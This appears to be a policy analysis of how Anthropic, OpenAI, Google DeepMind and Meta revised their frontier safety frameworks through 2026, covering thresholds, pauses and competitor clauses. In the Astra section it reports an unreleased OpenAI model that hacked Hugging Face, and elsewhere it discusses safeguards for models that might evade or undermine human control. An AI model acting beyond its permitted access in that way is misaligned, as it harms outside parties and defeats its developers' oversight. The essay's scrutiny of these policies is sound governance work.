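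Anthropic has met at least one of the Roadmap's nonbinding goals early. In February it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it finished in October 2026. It is harder to tell from this how Anthropic would treat a goal that required it to delay a product.

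### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Three of the revisions affect when the company might have to pause or submit to review.

In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic added that the appendix doesn't prevent it from taking other precautions. In the current wording, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic was right to call this a clarification, because a company can always consider pausing. "Consider" is on the third rung of Zhu's ladder of verbs, alongside "may".

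Version 3.1 also redefined the threshold for automated research, which determines whether a model is highly capable. The April text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave two ways to reach it. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress in AI capabilities had doubled, or was about to double, compared with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. For the second, the company also had to find it plausible that automation explained much of the doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if developers normally achieve a ninefold gain in effective scale each year, they would instead achieve an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

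Later in April, Anthropic strengthened the policy in version 3.2 by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, said the Trust had not requested a review of the August Risk Report. He thought it should request one for the next report at the latest.

In version 3.3, in May, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" a threat actor. Now it must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which demands more ability. But Anthropic also reduced the harm required, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable with it. The new definition is more precise, and it isn't clear which threshold a model would cross first.

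In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic made the automated-research threshold harder to reach. Progress must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI. If progress would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, and AI tools restored it, this could have counted as a doubling under version 3.1 but does not under version 3.4. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress gives little reason to expect. The distinction is sensible, but Anthropic drew it when it was already close to the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, when the threshold was 2. That report covered Anthropic's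 models as of 15 July, a week after the change. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

Anthropic also reduced access to the unredacted reports inside the company. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance would see them, and the company had cited this as a check on excessive redaction. Version 3.4 guarantees access for at least 200 employees, and the rest see a lightly redacted copy. In the same revision, Anthropic promised to disclose where it had redacted the public version.

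In early November Anthropic told investors that it might rewrite the policy again, according to *Anthropic* (2026), a briefing from the newsletter Ghosts in the Machine. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

### The defence and the critics

Anthropic defended version 3.0 by reporting which parts of the old policy had worked and which had failed. Making safeguards a condition of launching models had pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous content, and meeting the ASL-3 standard had proved affordable. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though it couldn't show that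 the risk was high either. Even a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

The company also feared that no single developer could implement the highest safeguards. It cited RAND's judgment that the top security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

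Karnofsky, who promoted if-then commitments before defending their revision, thinks version 3.0 corrects flaws in the original design. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. His point about the old warning is fair. Anthropic never promised that the policy was permanent, and critics who treated it as irrevocable were mistaken. But a promise can matter a great deal even if the company that made it can withdraw it, and Anthropic itself credited the policy with making it build safeguards.

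*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more mixed. GovAI credits company frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, but also shows that Anthropic turned several of its unilateral commitments into recommendations. Both points matter because others had built on the version that Anthropic then weakened.

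Mowshowitz is more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he calls what remains "soft 'commitments'". He thinks the most important are the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the points at which senior people or the trust can veto a big advance. He finds some good details in the Roadmap but considers most of it very high-level, and he thinks the commitments don't match the dangers of automated research.

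Anthropic's evidence supports a narrower change than the one it made. Ambiguous tests are a reason to rewrite a threshold or to act before a model clearly crosses it. Anthropic had acted early with ASL-3, adding the safeguards while still unsure that its model needed them, and it described the burden as reasonable. The impossibility of reaching the highest security level is a reason not to promise that level, but it doesn't justify dropping the promise to wait for safeguards that the company can build. Anthropic relied on a different argument for that.

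### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

Anthropic argued that what matters is the total risk from all AI developers. If one company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most capable models or influence the other developers. On this view, a responsible developer could make the world more dangerous by keeping its promise to pause.

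This could happen, but the argument leaves out that a pause also removes the risk the company's own model would have added. By definition, that risk isn't small, because the old promise applied only when the company had a dangerous model without the safeguards it had itself judged necessary. The argument's "responsible developer" is therefore about to do something it considers unsafe. Whether it should go ahead depends on whether its continued research and influence would prevent more harm than its inadequately protected model would cause, and Anthropic gave no estimate of either.

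The argument is weakest for security. If thieves can steal a company's most capable model, the company may end up supplying the careless developers it hopes to outpace. Training a better model before the company can protect it gives thieves more to gain. The rule in version 2.2 dealt with this problem by requiring training to stop until the security was ready.

The strength of Anthropic's argument also depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that waits two months for better filters will probably still be near the front of the field, but the argument is strong when the company must wait for security that nobody knows how to build, because it may never return to the front. Anthropic could have kept the pause for safeguards it could achieve and set a time limit for the rest.

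Anthropic could also have kept version 2.2's exception for reckless rivals. This was a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has released, or will release, a comparable system without them. To use it, Anthropic had to acknowledge the risk openly. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to pause only if it has a significant lead or its rivals are all safe, so in other cases it needs no exception. It must get approval from the board and the trust only when it relies heavily on a comparison with other companies, which preserves some of that openness in those cases.

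Anthropic acknowledged when it published version 3.0 that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it was asking readers to accept the loss of the promise based on a forecast.

### The training delay of November 2026

Nine months later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had on its own delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that "we would require a higher standard of alignment and security than we had". Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision and that "we undertook it proactively".

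Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from its core model-building teams to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company separately paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

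The policy may have required the delay. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", referring to the threshold for automated research. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but they make the policy hard to apply, because the promises to delay depend on Anthropic having built, or being about to build, a highly capable model, and the filing doesn't identify one.

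Even if Anthropic was about to build such a model, it would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon do the same. By Amodei's own account, it could not have had that evidence. He called six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The other promise would have required strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model could show that it was safe. Amodei relied on neither promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he listed the company's actions as voluntary first steps towards rules that he wanted governments to adopt. Management chose the delay, which the policy almost certainly did not require.

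The earlier policy might well have required the 2026 delay. In version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress was the higher of two research thresholds, and it called for safeguards beyond ASL-3. If Anthropic had made the same finding under that version without the necessary security, it would have had to stop training stronger models. Anthropic waited in 2026 for much the same reason, because its protections were not good enough. But it chose the standard for this delay itself, and it can start training in January or earlier without breaking any commitment.

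Anthropic has shown restraint outside its policy before. It kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from public release because of what it could do in cyberattacks, and *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary of the policy, notes that the company made this judgment separately and that the policy didn't require it. Supporters can reasonably say that such choices are better evidence of a company's character than the wording of a promise. But two voluntary decisions can't show what the people in charge would do when they would prefer not to keep a promise, which may be when keeping it is hardest.

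The delay also bears on the case against pausing alone, because Anthropic did pause alone, at least briefly, and the immediate commercial damage seems to have been slight. Its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and a six-week delay doesn't show how much a year-long one would cost. But it does suggest that Anthropic could have afforded to keep a binding promise to make short delays.

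Amodei would prefer a law that binds every company. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei asked for legislation to block companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023. A law would address Anthropic's objection that its rivals might not stop, but the company has not restored the promise to its own policy in the meantime.

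## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its clause about competitors

OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that becomes too dangerous, and in August 2026 one of its models tested that promise. But its policy also lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. The first version of the policy, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had no such clause. OpenAI added it in the second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Zhu lists no later version, though OpenAI (2026) has since published a companion document, the Frontier Governance Framework, on legal requirements in California and the EU.

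### Risk levels and who decides

In the beta version, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored each model with and without safeguards, using the same tests. The score with safeguards determined whether the company could release the model or develop it further.

In version 2, OpenAI kept only the High and Critical levels and dropped the second score. It now judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

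| | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| To release a model | It must score medium or below with safeguards on | If it reaches High, safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk |
| To keep developing it | It must score high or below with safeguards on | If it reaches Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before covered releases, and during development if OpenAI expects a possible severe risk |
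| Reports to the board | Monthly | When a board committee requires them |

OpenAI had a good reason to drop the second score. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, yet still give that knowledge to someone who gets round the refusals. OpenAI said in its changelog that repeating the tests was a flawed way to judge safeguards. But the beta version had a definite pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from AI Lab Watch, called the new High standard "super vague", because its requirement, to sufficiently minimize the risk, would be the right goal for a model at any level. The post also welcomed OpenAI's new attention to models that might act against the company's wishes during internal use.

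The decision process stayed much the same. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can also decide without consulting the group.

The beta version assigned the testing and the monthly reports to a dedicated Preparedness team, which version 2 doesn't mention. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is correct, OpenAI disbanded a team that the beta version had required, but didn't break version 2.

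### What the changelog left out

OpenAI described its revision in a twelve-item changelog. Zhu identified 42 material changes and judged that OpenAI clearly disclosed 18, vaguely indicated 14 and omitted 10. Of the 41 commitments that Zhu traced from the beta version, OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated 30 and strengthened two.

OpenAI did disclose the new risk categories. It said it would still track three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new group called "Research Categories", which it studies but doesn't have to test before each major release. That group also includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, which was previously part of the autonomy category.

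OpenAI removed persuasion from version 2 of the framework. The first worked example in the beta version described OpenAI holding back a highly persuasive model until safeguards reduced the risk to medium. Version 2 has no such condition. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had made a mandatory test for disinformation risks voluntary.

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It wrote that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of the related problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would continue to restrict political uses of its products and investigate influence operations.

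In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz replied that the need for a wider response didn't excuse OpenAI from acting. He pointed to the beta version's Critical level, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for ordinary political messaging but hard to accept for such a model, which the company had called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". The argument also doesn't explain why persuasion isn't a Research Category, since OpenAI created that group for risks that don't meet its criteria.

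OpenAI didn't mention footnote 6 in the changelog, which covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantizing an existing model. Distilling means training one model to imitate another, fine-tuning means training a model further on selected data, and quantizing means storing a model's weights less precisely to save computing power. If the original model was below the High threshold, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless OpenAI has reason to believe that it is significantly more capable than the original.

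This is sensible for a quantized copy, which is unlikely to be more capable than the original. It is riskier for fine-tuning, which can teach a model new skills. Elsewhere in version 2, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. In the beta version, it had promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. Under the footnote, it has to do more only if it has a reason to suspect a large change, and it might not find that reason without testing.

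The changelog also doesn't mention that OpenAI dropped a commitment on outside access. In the beta version, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Zhu found only a discretionary clause in its place, under which OpenAI will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. OpenAI also dropped a promise that independent third parties would audit its evaluations.

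OpenAI has continued to give outsiders access to its models. The contents page of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, lists evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. But OpenAI could refuse such access for its next model without violating version 2 of the framework.

### The competitor clause

OpenAI's competitor clause applies if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that type of capability, under four conditions:

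- It must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's poorly protected model would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model may inconvenience legitimate users without stopping many attacks. OpenAI added the fourth condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

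The changelog mentions this clause but describes the change as clarifying OpenAI's "focus on marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. The beta version had no competitor clause to clarify. The changelog also doesn't make clear that OpenAI might lower its safeguards. OpenAI was more open in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" and listed the conditions. Both accounts refer only to a rival releasing a model, but the clause also covers a model that a rival has developed but hasn't released.

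OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk from models other companies have released. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards, and nothing in that part of the framework requires OpenAI to tell the public.

### How two companies could lower their safeguards in turn

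Google DeepMind's framework has similar wording, so a company that uses such a clause may face a rival that has one too. Suppose companies A and B both adopt OpenAI's conditions, and each initially lets through 5 of every 100 dangerous requests. Neither can see all of the other's safeguards, so each overestimates how many the other lets through by 10 per 100.

A believes that 15 requests get past B's safeguards, so it relaxes its own until 14 get through. By its own estimate, A is still safer than B, so attackers gain nothing from the change. B then makes the same mistake about A.

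| Company that acts | Failures it thinks its rival has, per 100 | Failures it then allows, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 14 |
| B | 24 | 23 |
| A | 33 | 32 |
| B | 42 | 41 |

After two rounds, attackers succeed with B's model 41 times in 100 instead of 5. Each company announced every change and believed it was meeting all the conditions.

If the measurements had been accurate, neither company could have relaxed its safeguards first. Even if B's safeguards really had been weaker, A could have relaxed only to just above B's level, and B could not have responded by going lower. OpenAI's fourth condition therefore offers protection only if companies know how good their rivals' safeguards are. Companies often keep these details secret so that people can't get around the safeguards. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether its confirmation was rigorous enough.

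Two companies can also lower their safeguards in response to each other without either making a mistake, because the clause applies separately to each type of capability. If company A has better protection against biological misuse and company B against cyberattacks, each can reduce its stronger protection to slightly above the other's level. Attackers gain little at first, since they could already use the weaker model in each area. But if B later improves its biological safeguards, the clause does not require A to restore its own, and B likewise need not restore its cyberattack safeguards if A improves.

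### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself acted harmfully, as Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, concluded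 that the wording was unambiguous.

Version 2 of the framework gives OpenAI some support. In the table entry for High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI describes the danger of a model that gets round its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the list of required safeguards calls for misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" without making autonomy a condition.

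An appendix makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend. In it, the company lists several arguments it could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are adequate. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, which OpenAI would support with tests of long-range autonomy. If the requirement applied only to models that can act autonomously, OpenAI could never use this argument. The more natural reading is that OpenAI must either show that a High model lacks autonomy or protect against it. If it couldn't test for autonomy reliably, it needed to rely on one of the other arguments.

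OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a few words to the table in 2025. After it released the model, the company had a commercial interest in the narrower reading. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the question before release.

### Astra and the pause of August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown.

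Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader pause. For two weeks, the company had stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn from rewards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

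The framework was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI also cited an incident in which another of its unreleased models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made the work more urgent. Fortune reported that OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical, though OpenAI itself said that day that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

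OpenAI may not have fully complied with version 2, which requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company went beyond this requirement by also pausing some training of other models, but it allowed some Astra training and evaluation to continue under the new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that Astra's rating was still unconfirmed, or that these security requirements were the safeguards it needed to specify. Version 2 doesn't settle the second argument, because it sets out detailed security controls only for High models and doesn't require OpenAI to publish the Critical standard or have anyone else approve it.

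OpenAI did publish much of what it was doing, and its measures were substantial. It isolated Astra's work from the internet more strictly and monitored every use of the model with tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security violation was false, OpenAI expected them to stop the activity. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

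OpenAI's 2025 edit to the framework may have helped to trigger them. Under the beta version, a model reached the Critical level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. Version 2 changed the first test to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to meet. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating, it described a model that could attack many well-protected systems, not all software, so Astra might not have met the original version of that test. OpenAI didn't list this edit in its changelog either, although it made the policy stricter.

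Astra's system card is dated 3 September, two days after OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI released the model widely as GPT-6 Astra and called it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" in its *Safety overview*. Version 2 of the framework allows such a release if OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient. The beta version would have allowed it only if the model had scored medium or below with the safeguards on.

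In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical under the old version.

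## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: numbers, named bodies and release bans

Five months after OpenAI adopted its competitor clause, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also made rivals' safeguards a factor in Google's release decisions. In the same revision, Google removed two numbers from its thresholds and the names of the councils that oversaw its safety plans. In 2026 Meta replaced its ban on releasing high-risk models with permission to release them under certain conditions, and xAI dropped a numerical limit on dishonesty. Some of these edits removed real protection, but others removed wording that had never required much.

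### Google DeepMind's version 3.0

Google DeepMind (2024) called its first framework "exploratory" and expected to change it significantly as it learned more. In February 2025 it released version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which added a section on models that might deliberately undermine human control. The company also removed autonomy as a separate risk, explaining in a footnote that the new section covered most of the danger. Version 3.0 followed in September.

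| | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Research threshold: how much faster AI progress must be | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Research threshold: the model's part in it | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" |
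| Help with major cyberattacks | cuts costs by "an order of magnitude or more" | enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Who reviews safety decisions | bodies "such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council" | "the appropriate governance function" |
| The safety case after release | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
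| Rivals' models, when judging safeguards against misuse | not among the listed factors | "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models" |

Losing the dates may matter more than losing the "2x", which was only an example, so Google could always have argued that some other figure was substantial. Suppose AI progress ran at a steady speed from 2020 to 2024, was one and a half times as fast in 2025, and was twice as fast in 2026. The 2026 rate is double the 2020–2024 rate but only a third higher than the 2025 rate, an increase Google could reasonably call less than substantial. "Historical rates" permits either comparison, and under the second, staying below the threshold gets easier each year as faster years enter the record. A stated multiple also gives outsiders something to calculate, as METR did for Anthropic's threshold.

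Google deleted "Can or", so the threshold no longer covers a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet been used to do so. This fits poorly with the safeguard attached to the threshold, which is stronger security against theft, because a thief could use capabilities that Google hasn't. Google DeepMind's partial answer is that it doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress should be good evidence of what its models can do. It also kept its "alert thresholds", which should flag a model before it reaches the main threshold.

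The change to the cyberattack threshold looks more like a correction. Under version 2.0, a model that made major attacks five times cheaper would have fallen short of the tenfold requirement, even if it led to a wave of attacks on hospitals. The new threshold is based on expected harm, which is closer to what the framework is supposed to prevent. But Google didn't define "severe", so applying the threshold now depends on the judgment of staff, who could have debated the old measure using figures.

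Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. That could justify a narrower threshold, but it doesn't explain why the new definitions have fewer numbers and no dates. Zhu traced 24 material changes to existing commitments in this revision. Seven strengthened a commitment, and 17 weakened, removed or relocated one. Google's announcement didn't clearly disclose any of the 17.

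### Councils, updates and rivals

The old wording on governance also left Google some discretion. It named three councils, but introduced them with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so Google could already choose which one approved a plan. Google committed more firmly to having the AGI Safety Council periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. An employee or a journalist could have asked whether that council had met and what it had concluded, which is hard to ask about an "appropriate governance function". A council's name can go out of date when a company reorganises, but Google could have updated the name.

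Zhu uses the edit to safety cases to illustrate a drop from "will" to "may". Google also removed the reference to red-teaming after release. Under version 2.0, it would have kept attacking its own safeguards and revised its argument for the model's safety accordingly. Now it can wait for monitoring to show a problem. Version 3.0 requires the governance function to review any material update to a safety case, but Google decides whether to make an update.

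Google also deleted a sentence saying that its response to a dangerous model "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The word "may" meant this was never a commitment to pause, but it was the framework's only explicit mention of pausing development. Google still requires an approved safety case before it releases a model that has crossed a misuse threshold.

The new provision on rivals has fewer conditions than OpenAI's clause. Google DeepMind gives the example of another company's public model that has the same dangerous capability and less effective safeguards, and reasons that releasing its own model would then be less likely to materially increase the risk. Unlike OpenAI, Google doesn't have to announce that it has relaxed its safeguards or keep them stronger than its rival's.

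Google may accept less than the recommended level of security against theft if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" of similar capability. Weak security on those models can therefore help to justify weak security at Google. Version 2.0 also allowed Google to adjust its security recommendations in light of other companies' models, but its example was models that were already widely available and had no demonstrated link to severe harm. In version 3.0, the equivalent example is models with weaker security.

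Google did remove a broader exception. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind had warned that it might not adopt the framework's protocols unless other companies adopted similar ones. It could have cited that warning to abandon almost any part of the framework. The remaining provisions are narrower, but they are part of the ordinary procedure for approving a model, so staff can apply them to every release that crosses a threshold.

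The revision had some clear improvements. Google added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Google also extended safety-case review beyond general public releases to other external releases. It required a review before large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research, since such models could do damage without leaving the company. Flynn and colleagues explained the manipulation threshold and the internal reviews.

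### What version 3.1 strengthened

Seven months later, Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Zhu counted ten existing commitments that became stronger, six that became weaker and eleven new ones.

Under version 3.0, a model that had crossed a threshold counted as acceptable "if, for example," its safeguards and security were adequate, so Google could have accepted a model on grounds it hadn't listed. In one of the most useful edits, Google removed "for example" in version 3.1, which turned the examples into conditions. The conditions are still flexible, because Google can decide that its security is adequate without reaching the recommended level.

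Google raised that recommended level for all its misuse thresholds. The new standard, Security Level 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups to the second of RAND's five levels. Google gives background checks, a team dedicated to insider risk and round-the-clock incident response as examples of possible measures, but doesn't promise any particular one. Even so, it was recommending more protection against its own staff, a year after Anthropic had decided to reduce the insider protection it asked for.

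It also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for "significant" harm set below the existing ones for "severe" harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google can't rule out that they could undermine human control. In version 3.0, Google had described its approach to such models as "illustrative only" and wrote that it "may" monitor their reasoning in high-stakes internal uses. Under version 3.1, Google will periodically assess the risk from these models and add safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable.

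*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomed the earlier thresholds and better security. It pointed out that the two thresholds for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google hadn't explained how they differ in practice. It also called the new governance section thin. There, Google describes its responsibilities as "clearly defined" but doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

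Version 3.1 didn't bring back the "2x", the dates, the councils or the promise to update safety cases, and it loosened a few more commitments. Google had promised to update the framework at least once a year and now promises only to review it, which doesn't require any changes. More importantly, Google added that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific safeguards, because it can't always anticipate what will work. That is probably true, but researchers had proposed these frameworks largely so that companies would choose their safeguards before they had a finished model to sell.

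Google published a six-item changelog with version 3.1, the first time it had itemised the changes in a revision. According to Zhu's coding, the changelog clearly disclosed eight of the ten commitments Google had strengthened and none of the six it had weakened.

### Meta's release ban

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its Frontier AI Framework in April 2026, changes what the company does at each level of risk. The changelog quotes the old and new instructions together:

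| Risk rating | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate or lower | "Release" | "Deploy" |

The change for high-risk models is smaller than it looks, because both versions require Meta to hold back a model if it can't reduce the risk to moderate levels. Version 1.1 also required Meta to reduce the risk to that level, and *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpreted this as allowing release afterwards. Version 2 permits release only if Meta has "defined, implemented and validated" safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate levels.

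Much therefore depends on how Meta validates its safeguards, and version 2 is unusually specific about this. In its example for biology, Meta requires at least 80 percent refusals or safe responses on a set of dangerous questions called BioTIER, and at least 40 percent when someone uses typical tricks to get round the safeguards. A model could pass while responding unsafely to 20 percent of plain requests and 60 percent of disguised ones. These figures are only part of Meta's case for a release, and it may raise them for more dangerous models, but they seem very low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025 SaferAI had found no measurable target of this kind in any company's framework. Because Meta published one, critics can at least see what it means by "robust".

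Meta loosened the critical level more. In version 1.1, Meta wrote that "we will stop development" and take the measures in its table of thresholds if a model reached that level and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk. Version 2 drops the promise to stop and keeps only the measures. Its table lets Meta continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but a stricter passage elsewhere allows this only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta also describes the security needed for some critical models as "functionally incompatible with continued active development", so it might have to stop most work on such a model even though the heading says to develop it. These passages are harder to reconcile than the two that led to OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

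In return, Meta made the higher ratings easier to reach. Version 1.1 reserved the critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objected that nobody could tell how to interpret "uniquely". A rival's similar model might have been enough to exempt Meta's. Under version 2, a model is critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning it could be a material factor in the outcome. A model can also be critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. More models will probably qualify, but the rating no longer leads automatically to a stop.

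### What Meta added

Zhu counted 57 new commitments in Meta's revision, more than in any other. Meta also strengthened 13 existing commitments and weakened 11. It added loss of control as a risk, and promised to publish a report on the dangers of each frontier model it releases widely and to protect employees who report violations of the framework. It named the two officers responsible for decisions, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, seven months after Google removed the names of its councils.

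Some of the additions are precise enough for an auditor to check. In cybersecurity, Meta first gives the model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking challenges. If the model's success rate reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and bars the planned release at least until it has run harder tests.

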